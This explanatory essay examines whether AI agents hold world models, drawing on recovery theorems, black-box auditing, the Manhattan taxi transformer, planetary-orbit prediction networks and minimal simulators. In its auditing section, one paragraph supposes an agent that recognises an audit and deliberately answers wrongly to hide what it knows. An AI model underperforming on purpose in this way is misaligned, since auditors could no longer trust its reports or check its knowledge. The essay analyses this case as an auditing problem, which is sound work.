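Suppose the post robot has a one in a thousand chance of falling each time it passes a staircase. At depth 201 with δ = 0.04, the theorem allows an error of 0.003, three times the true probability. A goal of this depth has 100 tries, and the robot will complete all of them without falling 90% of the time. A robot that believes falls are impossible will therefore make the same bets as one that knows the true risk. Their bets on whether at least one fall will occur start to differ at 693 tries, which requires a goal of depth 1,387.

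Richens and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect agents, and agents with shorter goals, need to learn only the more common transitions. This is harmless for many purposes, but accidents are often rare, so an agent can meet a demanding standard of competence without learning about them.

An agent doesn't have to learn a distinction that never affects its success. Nayebi makes this point about all theorems of this kind. The blind navigation agents could forget dead ends because nobody sent them back there. Nayebi also proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and their memories make no unnecessary distinctions, they must keep the same distinctions, even if they encode them differently. But real agents may keep more than they need. If the robot's tests never involve the faces of the people it passes, we can't tell from its bets whether it remembers them.

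### Information in a policy and a model in use

Richens and colleagues prove that a policy contains the information in a world model, but they say explicitly that this does not show that the agent uses a model, for example to plan. The robot could store a list of answers about the sticky door, "more than" for k from 0 to 6 and "at most" for the rest. An outsider would recover 0.7 from this list just as easily as from a robot that calculates its bets. But the robot with the list could not work out how long to allow for a trip through the door unless someone gave it the outsider's recovery algorithm.

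A list like this is plausible for a few questions, but much less so for all the goals the theorem covers. Cifuentes notes that the number of these goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?*, an essay on an online forum, argues informally that an agent with little memory can store good responses to only some situations. If a new situation is too different from all of them, the agent can't combine its stored responses into a good one, and training will push it to work out the state of its environment instead. The essay doesn't prove this or specify how large an environment has to be. Still, limited memory is a better reason than the recovery theorem to expect that an agent uses a world model, because a stored list of answers would also satisfy the theorem.

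### Auditing an agent whose internals are closed

If a company lets outsiders use an agent but doesn't give them access to its network, they can't train a probe or intervene on the network's activity, but they can still offer the agent bets. Even when both methods are possible, the recovery algorithm has the advantage that it isn't trained, whereas a probe learns from labelled examples, so part of what it finds may come from its own training. The algorithm needs a list of states and actions in which to express the goals, and the agent must understand those states and actions in the same way.

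A full audit is feasible only for small environments. A building with 100 rooms and four possible actions has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 combinations of room, action and result. At four questions each, an auditor would need 160,000 questions to recover them to the precision of ten tries. If the doors may also be locked, there are far too many states to cover, and an auditor would have to ask about only a few important transitions, such as the one by the staircase.

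Richens and colleagues hope that extracted models could help people supervise agents that know more about an environment than they do. A supervisor could use the model to check whether a plan is safe. The guarantee gets stronger as agents get better at long goals, which is also when supervision gets harder. But the supervisor first has to show that the agent is competent, and the agent's failure rate is measured against the best possible policy. Nobody knows how well that policy would do in an environment that nobody understands. Lu and colleagues' check also needs the true probabilities, so it works best in environments the supervisor already understands.

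For this reason, Lu and colleagues call their method a "scoped audit". The audit, run in a test environment that the auditor trusts, supports claims such as "the agent predicts these 40 transitions accurately". They make no claim about transitions that fail the check, since either a bad model or bad planning could be the cause. An auditor may therefore underestimate how accurate an agent's world model is. Richens and colleagues note that a probe might find knowledge in a network that plans too badly for its choices to reveal it. The behaviour of a network trained on Manhattan taxi routes was a poor guide to its internal map.

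The theorems also assume that an agent tries to achieve the goals it is given. An agent that recognised an audit and had a reason to hide what it knew could deliberately switch bets at k = 4, and an auditor who assumed it was competent would record a probability of 0.4. The auditor could have the agent play out some of the bets and count how often it succeeds. If it did badly, the auditor would know not to trust the estimate but still not know what the agent believes about the door.

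## The Manhattan taxi model: wrong routes from an accurate map

An agent can also contain a better map than its choices suggest. The best-documented case is a transformer trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. In 2024, researchers who studied its routes concluded that it had no coherent map of the city. In September 2026, another team examined the same network's internals and found an almost entirely correct map.

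### A network trained on directions

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) represents Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. Each route is written as a starting intersection, a destination, a list of turns ("N NW NE E") and an end marker. The network reads the text so far and predicts the next turn, which is legal if a street leaves the taxi's current intersection in that direction. The text doesn't include the intersections along the way, so the network has to work out where the taxi is to predict legal turns reliably.

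The researchers trained networks on three kinds of route: shortest paths between real pickup and drop-off points, shortest paths with simulated traffic, and random walks. The dispute is mainly about the random-walk network, which did best. It has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 91 million routes. Its most likely next turn was legal at least 99% of the time, and a linear probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from its activations with 99% accuracy.

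Vafa and colleagues distrust tests that check one turn at a time, because a program can pass them without a world model. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

### Rebuilding the map from the routes

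They therefore tried to draw the map that the network's routes imply. They had the network generate a route for each of 6,400 random pairs of start and destination, and a program then traced each route across Manhattan. As long as the turns were legal, the program drew the real streets. If a route turned north-west where no street runs north-west, the program added one. To choose where the new street led, it checked every intersection within half a mile and picked the one from which the rest of the route would stay legal for longest. It allowed at most four streets out of any intersection, with only one in each direction, and could not fit 1,987 of the routes.

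The map rebuilt from the network's routes had streets labelled north-west that headed east, and others that passed over their neighbours like flyovers. As a control, the researchers took correct routes and changed a turn in a fifth of them, to match the network's share of invalid routes. The map rebuilt from these looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network's errors were not just occasional mistakes in writing out turns from a correct map.

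I think this control rules out less than it seems. If someone changes one turn in a correct route, the later turns still fit the street the taxi should have taken, so the program draws a false street alongside a real one. If the network loses track of the taxi's position, its later turns may fit an intersection several blocks away, in which case the program draws a street there. A network with a perfect map could therefore produce a tangled drawing if it sometimes lost track of the taxi.

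### Compression, distinction and detours

The other tests draw on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory. If two routes end at the same intersection with the same destination, exactly the same continuations are legal after both. If they end at different intersections, some continuation is legal after one and illegal after the other, though that continuation may be several turns long.

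The compression test compares two routes of equal length that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The researchers sampled 30 complete continuations after the first route, then checked whether the network gave every turn in them a probability above 1% after the second. The pair failed if any turn fell below that threshold. A perfect score is 1. The network trained on random walks scored 0.50, the one trained on shortest paths without traffic scored 0.10, and the one trained on shortest paths with traffic scored 0.05.

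The distinction test uses routes that end in different states, so the network should accept some continuations after one route and reject them after the other. Recall is the share of true differences that the network detects, and precision is the share of the differences it detects that are real. The random-walk network scored 1.00 on recall and 0.99 on precision, so it almost never confused two places. However, it often treated the same place differently depending on how the taxi had got there.

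These scores depend on the threshold, which is the minimum probability the network must give a turn for it to count as accepted. At one in a million, compression rose to 0.99, but recall fell to 0.11 because the network accepted nearly everything. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network is incoherent at every threshold, but at one in ten thousand it scored 0.79 on compression and at least 0.97 on both measures of distinction, much better than the headline result.

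They also tested detours. Before each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn to which it had assigned the lowest probability. When they replaced 50% of turns on average, the network still produced a valid route 93% of the time. At 75%, this fell to 51%. The network trained on plain shortest paths mostly failed even when only one turn in ten was a detour.

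Vafa and colleagues called the networks "very far from recovering the true street map". MIT's article for the public, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), said that such a model gives near-perfect directions "without having formed an accurate internal map".

### Intersections inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, combined probes with interventions on the random-walk network. The approach goes back to *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves and read the board position from its activity with an error rate as low as 1.7%. When they edited the activity so that one square appeared to hold a different disc, the network's predicted moves fitted the altered board, averaging 0.12 errors per position, compared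 with 2.68 for unchanged predictions.

The taxi network represents the current step as 1,600 numbers at each of its 48 layers. Beckmann and colleagues averaged these numbers over many visits to one intersection and subtracted the average over all intersections. They used the resulting direction in 1,600-dimensional space as the network's code for that intersection. To locate the taxi on a new route, they chose the intersection whose average was closest to the current activity. At layer 18, this method was correct on at least 90% of visits for 99.6% of intersections.

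Vafa and colleagues' own probe had already found the taxi's position, so the more important question is whether the network uses it. Suppose the taxi is just south of its destination and has to go north. Another intersection lies just east of the destination, and a taxi there would have to go west. Beckmann and colleagues edited the activity h at layer 11 to "teleport" the taxi:

h′ = h + 1.5 u_east − 1.5 u_south

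where u_east and u_south are the directions for the two intersections. If the network relies on this code, it should now predict "west". In 200 such cases, the edit produced the right turn 93% of the time, compared with 8% for random intersection directions and never without an edit. Over the whole city, it worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, and more than half the time for 94.0%.

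### Where each street leads

The code for an intersection also contains its legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues fed each intersection's average activity at layer 31 into the network's output step, skipping the layers in between, and counted any move with a probability above 1% as legal. This recovered the exact set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections.

A list of legal moves doesn't specify where each street leads. The network has a world model in the strict sense only if it can combine an intersection with a turn to get the next intersection. To test this, Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction representing an intersection into the network, gave it a turn, and measured which of 4,516 intersections gained the most activity. The correct one came first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. They also trained probes to predict where each possible turn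 would lead from the network's activity during ordinary rides. At intersections left out of the probes' training, the predictions were right 89.2% of the time.

This is good evidence, but weaker than the evidence for the intersections themselves. Beckmann and colleagues consider the insertion test less reliable than the probe. Over the later part of a smaller network's training, its top-five score on the insertion test fell from 59% to 32% while the probe's accuracy rose from 72% to 83%. They suspect that the test is too artificial, because it gives the network only one earlier position. But unlike the insertion test, a probe cannot show that the network uses the information it detects.

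### Tracking the taxi and heading for the goal

At each step, the network mostly updates a recent position, much as a robot updates its belief state, rather than recounting all the turns from the start. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the position code from all earlier steps of rides with about 30 moves, the accuracy of reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they kept the code for the last six positions, accuracy was 91.7%. Erasing the code for past turns made almost no difference.

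The network chooses among legal turns using a pair of directions in its activity that encode the bearing from the taxi to the destination. Beckmann and colleagues call this pair a goal compass. They could read the bearing from it with a typical error of 18°. When they set the compass to a bearing of their choice, the taxi headed that way with the same typical error.

Without the compass, the taxi stays on the streets but gets lost. On rides that started 18 to 32 moves from the destination, removing the compass cut the arrival rate from 94% to 23%, while more than 99% of turns remained legal. Even on rides that started three to six moves away, only 68% arrived without the compass.

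### Overlapping directions

The network represents 4,516 intersections in 1,600 dimensions, so their codes have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. It packs the codes more tightly than it has to, with 90% of the variance among their directions in 244 dimensions. This leaves most of the space free for other information, but the codes interfere with one another, as overlapping keys do in linear attention.

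The average intersection's direction is 48° from that of its nearest neighbour in this space. If the network marks the taxi's true position with a signal of strength s, an intersection whose direction is at an angle θ to the true one also receives s × cos θ, which is 0.67s at 48°. Random noise then has to add only 0.33s for the wrong intersection to become the most active. That is 165 when s is 500, but only 81 when s falls to 244. An intersection at a right angle to the true one receives none of the signal, so the noise would have to match all of s.

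The arrangement of the directions limits the damage. Manhattan's intersections have 104 different sets of legal moves, and intersections with the same set tend to have similar directions. For 91% of intersections, the direction is closer to the average for its own group than to the average for any other group. Closeness on the street map also makes directions more similar, but the effect is weaker. Beckmann and colleagues call the grouping by legal moves "affordance packing", after "affordance", the psychologists' term for an action that a situation allows.

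If the network confuses two intersections that allow the same legal moves, its next turn will still be legal. In 1.5% of steps during long test rides, the wrong intersection was the most active. In about two thirds of these cases, the network recovered the right position within five moves, with the help of its record of earlier positions.

The grouping may have begun as a by-product of the order in which the network learns, rather than as a protection against errors. When the smaller network had completed 1% of its training, Beckmann and colleagues could recover the exact legal moves for 98% of intersections, but could reliably identify only 22% of the intersections themselves. So the network probably learns which turns are legal before it learns to tell intersections apart, and the grouping is left over from that stage. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that training then preserves the grouping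 because it reduces errors, but they haven't tested this directly.

### Why the taxi leaves the streets

The routes that Vafa and colleagues used to rebuild the map were much harder than those in training. Start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training, and a network that imitates random walks takes a winding route. In this stress test, as Beckmann and colleagues call it, the taxi reached its destination on 81% of rides and made an illegal turn on 8.5%. (The 20% of invalid routes in the earlier paper probably include rides that stopped in the wrong place.)

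The position signal gets much weaker when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such situations make up 0.1% of steps in rides like those in training and 5.4% in the stress test, but they account for 57% of the rides that leave the streets. To show that a weak signal can cause illegal turns, Beckmann and colleagues weakened it and added noise on rides that were going well. The network then began to make illegal turns.

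They also tried to prevent illegal turns just before the model made them. The table shows what was wrong in each case and what share of the illegal turn's probability disappeared when they removed all position activity except the true signal.

| State of the position code | Share of illegal turns | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection that overlaps with the true one is most active | 25% | 80% |
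| The true intersection is most active, but others add illegal turns | 24% | 90% |
| A wrong intersection with little or no overlap is most active | 29% | 63% |
| The code is noisy and a signal to give up is active | 16% | 74% |

Detours cause the same problems. In 10,000 rides where each turn had a 75% chance of being forced, the network made an illegal turn on 25.6% and completed 63.6%. (Vafa and colleagues' figure of 51% had a standard error of 5 points, so their sample was probably only about 100 rides.) A single forced turn disturbed the position code no more than a turn the network chose. But detours force the least likely turn, which usually leads away from the destination, so repeated detours produce long rides that are still far from it.

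The compression test also depends on the length of the ride. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed. In every pair, they could read the correct shared intersection from the network after both routes. They then kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes the same and changed only the destination. The score was 0.98 when the destination was one to four moves away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away. At that longer distance, a typical continuation has 85 moves, so the 30 continuations contain about 2,550 moves, and any one of them can make the pair fail.

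A network can do fairly well on this test by making the same mistakes after both routes. The smaller network scored 0.40 very early in training, when only 1.8% of its rides stayed on the streets. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) introduced the smaller networks and used test routes chosen so that errors would be more likely to reflect the map than the difficulty of planning far ahead.

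### How much the repairs explain

If the network fails mainly because it loses track of its position, supplying the correct position should help. Beckmann and colleagues added the direction representing the correct intersection at layer 11 after every move. The share of stress-test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, the share of successful detour rides from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691.

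By my calculation, this edit prevented about two thirds of the stress-test failures, but only a quarter of the failed detour rides and a third of the compression failures. A stronger edit, or edits at more layers, might do better. Without evidence of that, we can't conclude that the network losing its place fully explains either the detour failures or the compression score. The edit also requires knowing the taxi's true position, so it helps diagnose the problem, but the network can't use it to correct itself.

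The two papers also mean different things by recovering a map. Vafa and colleagues say a network has recovered the map if the routes it would generate with more than negligible probability are exactly the legal ones. Beckmann and colleagues don't dispute that the random-walk network fails this test, but they refute the further inference that a tangled drawing shows a tangled map inside the network. The difference matters to developers because a network with a bad map needs to learn the streets again, whereas this one may only need practice on long rides far from the destination. Beckmann and colleagues propose this training but did not try it.

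The two smaller random-walk networks lost track of their position one-third and one-sixth as often as the large one. All three maps scored about the same, so a better map doesn't explain the difference. The smaller networks trained on the data six times and the large one only once, which may be part of the reason.

These results all concern a world with a fixed number of places, where a given turn from one intersection always leads to the same next intersection. Beckmann and colleagues also had the true map, which they needed to label the network's activity before averaging it. Their method can confirm that a network contains a map they already have, but it would be much harder to use on a network whose environment nobody has mapped.

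### Networks trained on shortest paths

The earlier conclusion is better supported for the networks trained on shortest paths. With the same averaging method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the network trained on plain shortest paths and 17% in the one trained with simulated traffic. Street probes were right 24% and 12% of the time, respectively. Both networks had a working goal compass but not much of a map. These results depend on the method, however. In a separate experiment on the plain shortest-path network, a linear probe identified the taxi's position with 92% accuracy, compared with 54% for averaging, though edits based on the probe were less effective at changing the network's turns.

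Models learn the map better from random walks than from shortest paths, possibly because shortest paths include only a few of the ways to reach a given corner. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random legal games scored 0.98 on compression and one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

Changing the training objective has helped less. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, still describe such networks as failing to encode the street layout. They trained one on shortest paths to predict up to eight steps ahead and to match its own later internal states. Its internal states became more similar when two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination, with similarity rising from 0.69 to 0.85, where 1 means identical. The compression score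 rose only from 0.108 to 0.143. This fits Beckmann and colleagues' finding that a network can represent the taxi's position consistently and still fail the compression test.

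## Accurate prediction and understanding: the planetary-orbit experiment

The taxi network had a better map than its routes suggested. A network that predicts the positions of planets raises the opposite doubt, because its predictions can be almost perfect without involving anything like the law of gravity. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same force explains tides and falling objects. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained on orbits gets from Kepler to Newton by itself. (Keyon Vafa also led the original taxi study.)

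The experiment used 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and represented each system as a sequence of 1,000 positions. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. It read each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins, which together spanned 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun). In new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position.

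### The inductive bias probe

Two learning algorithms can fit the same few examples but generalize differently to new cases. An algorithm's inductive bias is the way it tends to generalize. The inductive bias probe tests whether this tendency is consistent with a given world model. Researchers briefly train the network further on a small new task, then examine its answers to cases outside that training. Unlike a linear probe, this test doesn't read the network's internal activity.

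In the simplest example, an agent moves along a row of five places, starting at the first, and the network has learned to predict its next move. Each place gets a random label, 0 or 1. The network then trains on 100 move sequences, each with the label of the place where it ends, and labels other sequences. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end at the second place, so they should get the same label. One score measures how consistently the network gives matching labels to sequences that end in the same place, over many such tasks, and another measures how well it separates sequences that end in different places. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although the moves it predicted were always legal. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92.

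For planets, the state consists of positions, velocities and masses, and the labels are numbers. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets D in which the label is a simple function of the state, and trained a copy m_D of the network on each. They compared any two points xᵢ and xⱼ by

I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −E_D[(m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ))²]

which is near zero if the copies nearly always give both points similar values. They made the same comparison for an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. If the network also relied on the state, the same pairs would come out as similar. Instead, it often gave similar values to very different states and different values to nearly identical ones.

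But the probe can miss useful knowledge. On Othello, the trained transformer scored no better than an untrained one (0.70 against 0.71 for consistency, and 0.62 against 0.84 for separation). Yet when the researchers trained both to judge from a list of moves which player had more discs, the previously trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the initially untrained one 75.4%. Among trained networks of different types, those with better probe scores tended to do better on such tasks.

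### Five laws of gravity

Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as F = G m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on 1% of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the other 99% poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 9,000 systems with one planet each, and used symbolic regression, which automatically searches many formulas, to find the one that best fitted its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of test points.

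| Sample | Best formula for the network's forces |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of these formulas don't contain the distance. The same search found Newton's law all five times when applied to an oracle with access to the true state.

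Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network relies on piecemeal heuristics and extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. The evidence for different laws is weak, because all five samples came from one test set and one trained network. A search for short formulas returns a formula even when the predictions are irregular, so the table may show five bad fits to the same errors. The evidence that the network did not apply Newton's law is much stronger.

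One possible explanation for the network's failure is that the force depends on the planet's mass, which is hard to infer from its orbit because it hardly affects it. The researchers included two known forces from each test orbit in the training, but the network could use them only if it remembered which orbit they came from. This explanation doesn't apply to the solar-system test, because there they scaled the forces on each planet by the largest force on that planet. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' movements, and the search still returned the wrong law, F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

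The researchers gave a smaller version of the test to three commercial language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions and ten force values for each of five solar systems, but wasn't told that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor.

### What the orbits could teach

The network had little need for Newton's law to predict its training data. The simulation ignored the gravitational pull between planets and computed each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. A network that fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continues along it could predict these orbits as well as one that computes forces.

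Binning the positions also makes the force hard to detect. In half the sequences, positions are a week apart. A straight line through the Earth's last two weekly positions would miss the next one by about 0.0145 AU, the width of one bin. For a planet 10 AU from the sun, the gap is a hundredth of a bin. To detect the force, the network has to compare positions over much longer periods, which favours fitting the whole curve. Binning doesn't account for errors in the force's direction, because the input contains the positions of both the planet and the star, and the force on the planet points towards the star.

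### Changing the inputs and shortening the memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the bins. The network begins with an unrelated random vector for each bin and has to learn which bins are neighbours. In the published network, a linear probe on these vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, where 1 is perfect. In a smaller experiment with a point swinging along a line, the error of this internal map followed

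1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

for V bins and D training positions. To double the number of bins without making the map worse, one needs about 2.2 times as much data.

Liu and colleagues therefore gave new networks plain coordinates. At first, small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. When the researchers added random noise to the past positions during training, the networks recovered from such errors and predicted better than networks with bins, whatever the amount of data.

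The force was still not the best-encoded quantity. In a network that could use the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. So Liu and colleagues cut the network's memory to the last two positions. For short time steps Δt, Newton's laws give

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a Δt²

where r(t) is the position at time t and a is the acceleration, which depends only on the current position if the star's mass is fixed. Two positions are then enough to predict the next. With this memory, the R² for the force rose to about 0.999, and for the ellipse it fell to about 0.9.

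The network with the longer memory predicted more accurately, because fitting a long curve averages out small errors. However, the force was harder to read from that network.

Liu and colleagues' fix depends on simplified data in which the star always has the same mass. In the original experiment, the mass varied from 0.5 to 5 times that of the sun. Two positions show how fast a planet is moving but not how strongly its star pulls, so a network that remembers only two positions could not predict those orbits reliably. Liu and colleagues also did not rerun the inductive bias probe or search for a formula. Their network encodes the force, but we don't know whether it would apply Newton's law to a new task.

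### Training on more than the next position

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and the long memory. In one version, they gave the planet's coordinates relative to its star and also trained the network to predict how its own internal activity would change as the planet moved. After they trained it on 25 forces per orbit, the average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force directions was 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the original design (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). When they doubled the star's mass without further training, the cosines fell to 0.41 and 0.27. The new version was clearly better but still far from Newton's law, and each design was pretrained only once.

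Another version computes each body's next movement from its distance to the other bodies and their relative motion. Its forecasts were the most accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.063 AU² over 128 steps. Here, too, a different version was best at force directions, and its forecast error was 0.140 AU².

A network with more physics built in has recovered the law of gravity from orbital data. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Lemos and colleagues, who built Newton's laws of motion into the network. Those laws connect force to movement, so the network only had to learn how the force depends on mass and distance.

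### Understanding as compression

In *Understanding as compression* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld argued that to understand something is to have a compressed representation of it from which one can generate the information one needs. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats compression as necessary for understanding but not sufficient. A hypothesis H compresses the data D if

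L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L is a length in bits and L(D | H) is what remains to be stored once we have the hypothesis.

The orbit network passes this test. At 32 bits each, its parameters take up about 3.5 billion bits, while its training data takes up about 255 billion, so it can't have stored the positions one by one.

But compression alone is no reason to prefer Newton to Kepler on these orbits. Listing 1,000 positions in the network's bins takes about 25,500 bits, while an ellipse takes five numbers (its size, shape and orientation, the planet's starting point and the period), or 160 bits, plus the rule for using them. Newton's description also takes five numbers (two for the starting position, two for the velocity and one for the star's mass). Newton's law becomes the better summary when the same description must also cover moons, tides and planets that disturb each other. The shortest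 summary of a single task can therefore leave out the general law, much as a value-equivalent model can leave out which office is which.

A perfect record may also contain no law. The list of positions is as accurate as its bins allow, but it can't be used to predict the next position. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) reports a similar failure in transformers trained on small worlds where repeating an action a fixed number of times leads back to the start. The networks learned every step in their training data, but for loops of four or five steps, they predicted at most 0.6% of the missing steps correctly, even when they had trained on paths that went all the way round.

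Freeborn requires the compressed model to track stable features of its subject, because a network can also compress its data with a shortcut, such as recognising an animal by the background of the photograph. On his account, a network can understand some properties of its subject better than others. By that standard, the orbit network understands something about the positions of planets and very little about the forces on them. He calls this patchy competence "fractured understanding".

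### A matching structure that the system uses

The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposed two conditions for representing the world. The relations between a system's internal parts must match relations between things in the world, and the system must use that match to guide its behaviour. Beckmann and colleagues say that the taxi network meets both, because its internal street map matches Manhattan's and changing the position it encodes changes the turns it makes.

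The evidence for the orbit networks is weaker. The original network has an imprecise map of coordinates, and Liu and colleagues' networks have a readable ellipse or force, which supports the first condition. Testing the second would require changing the encoded force and checking whether the predicted position moved accordingly, but Liu and colleagues relied on probes. Freeborn similarly counts only what a system can derive in its normal operation, and a network can't itself output a force that only a researcher's probe can read.

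Even a successful intervention would not show that a network understands gravity, because a network could meet both of Shea's conditions by encoding an ellipse and using it to predict, without encoding any force. We also have to ask which structure the network has matched.

### Explanations and changed conditions

Other philosophers treat understanding as an ability. James Woodward's account of explanation stresses questions about what would have happened if conditions had been different. Someone who knows Newton's law can answer many such questions that someone who knows only the ellipse cannot.

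If a passing body gave a planet a sudden push, Liu and colleagues' network with a two-position memory would need only the first two positions after the push, so it should predict the new path about as well as any other. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one. This example is consistent with Liu and colleagues' speculation that only a model of the mechanism can work in truly unfamiliar cases, but they did not test this.

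Suppose that a star of mass M suddenly loses half its mass. A planet on a circular orbit has v² = GM/r, which is the squared escape speed for a star of mass M/2, so the planet would escape. The network with the short memory would get this wrong too, because it learned about only one stellar mass. A model can therefore encode the force and still predict correctly under only some changed conditions.

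Asking a system for an explanation is not a reliable test either. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) describes a language agent, based on the model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, that had 16 rounds of experiments in a simulated world where the force weakens more slowly with distance than in Newton's inverse-square law. The agent wrote a program that predicted the test cases well, with a mean squared error of 0.0005, but it gave a clear and incorrect explanation that the force followed an inverse-square law.

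### Whether a world model is enough

*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) argues that even a good world model does not amount to human-level understanding, though it doesn't deny that AI systems could achieve such understanding. It defines a world model as an internal representation of objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. One example, from Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When someone enters 641, a certain domino never falls. A model that tracks every domino can predict this, and can explain it by saying that none of the domino's neighbours fell. But the best explanation is that 641 is prime, which is not a fact about the state of any domino.

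One reply is to add "641 is prime" to the model as a more abstract state. Gupta and Pruthi object that the idea of a world model then explains less and becomes harder to refute. Their objection is fair if researchers add whatever state they need after each failure, but researchers can also name the state in advance, look for it in a network and intervene on it. Such a state also helps with prediction, because anyone who knows that 641 is prime can work out which row of dominoes will fall with far less computation than simulating every domino would take.

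Angular momentum plays a similar role for orbits. It stays constant as a planet moves, which explains why the planet speeds up as it approaches its star. When Christou and colleagues also trained networks to predict angular momentum, the average forecast error over five runs fell from 0.86 to 0.14 AU², although the networks did not use that output in their forecasts. Training them to predict a comparison target that changes along the orbit instead raised the average error to 2.02 AU². But the error was lower with angular momentum than with that target in only three of the five runs, so its advantage is uncertain.

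Gupta and Pruthi's other examples are harder to answer by adding a state. They point out, following Henri Poincaré, that a reader can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. They also argue, following Karl Popper, that nobody understands Niels Bohr's model of the atom without knowing that he proposed it to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. The Bohr example seems to be about understanding a theory and its history, which a model of atoms doesn't need to contain. The proof example is more troubling for world models, because a reader who sees the point of a proof can often tell which steps would still work if the theorem changed, and a record of valid steps doesn't provide this ability.

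## The smallest sufficient model and why it can be unreadable

An engineer may also need a world model to test an agent in simulation before anyone relies on it. Simulating every detail of the environment would take far too much computation, and most details make no difference to the agent. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, work out how small a simulated world can be if no agent, however capable, could tell it from the full one. The title refers to the thought experiment in which a computer feeds plausible signals to a brain in a vat.

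Their condition is stricter than value equivalence, which only requires a model to get values right. The simulation must give every possible outcome the correct probability after any series of actions. Rosas and colleagues call the full set of these probabilities the agent's interface:

p(y₀, …, yₜ | a₀, …, aₜ)

Here a₀ to aₜ are the agent's actions and y₀ to yₜ are the outcomes it observes, which may include rewards. If two simulations have the same interface, no agent limited to those actions and observations can tell them apart, even if their internal workings differ.

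A program can't store the interface as a list because even two possible actions and two possible outcomes give 4²⁰ histories of 20 steps, about a trillion. The program can instead use a transducer, a machine with a memory state s. When it receives an action a, it produces an outcome y and moves to a new state s′ with probability κ(y, s′ | a, s). A partially observable Markov decision process is one kind of transducer. Every interface has at least one transducer, because the state can always be the complete history, but this state grows with every step.

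### A robot that sees only colours

Rosas and colleagues give the example of a robot that can move the top card of a deck to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and sees only whether the top card is red or black. A simulator that tracks the deck itself needs one state for every order of the cards. The paper's example has 13! states, about 6.2 billion, which corresponds to a deck of 13 cards. A full pack would need 52!, about 8 × 10⁶⁷.

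The usual way to shrink a transducer is bisimulation, which merges states that behave alike. Two states belong in the same group if, for every action, they produce each outcome with the same probability and then move to each group with the same probability. If we swap two red cards, the robot will never see a difference, so we can merge all orders with the same pattern of colours. With 7 red and 6 black cards, this leaves 1,716 patterns.

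The paper's own model is even smaller. It keeps only the numbers of red and black cards the robot has seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13² = 169 states. These counts are enough for one pass through the deck because, if the robot has seen r red and b black cards, the next card is red with probability (7 − r)/(13 − r − b), regardless of the order of the earlier cards.

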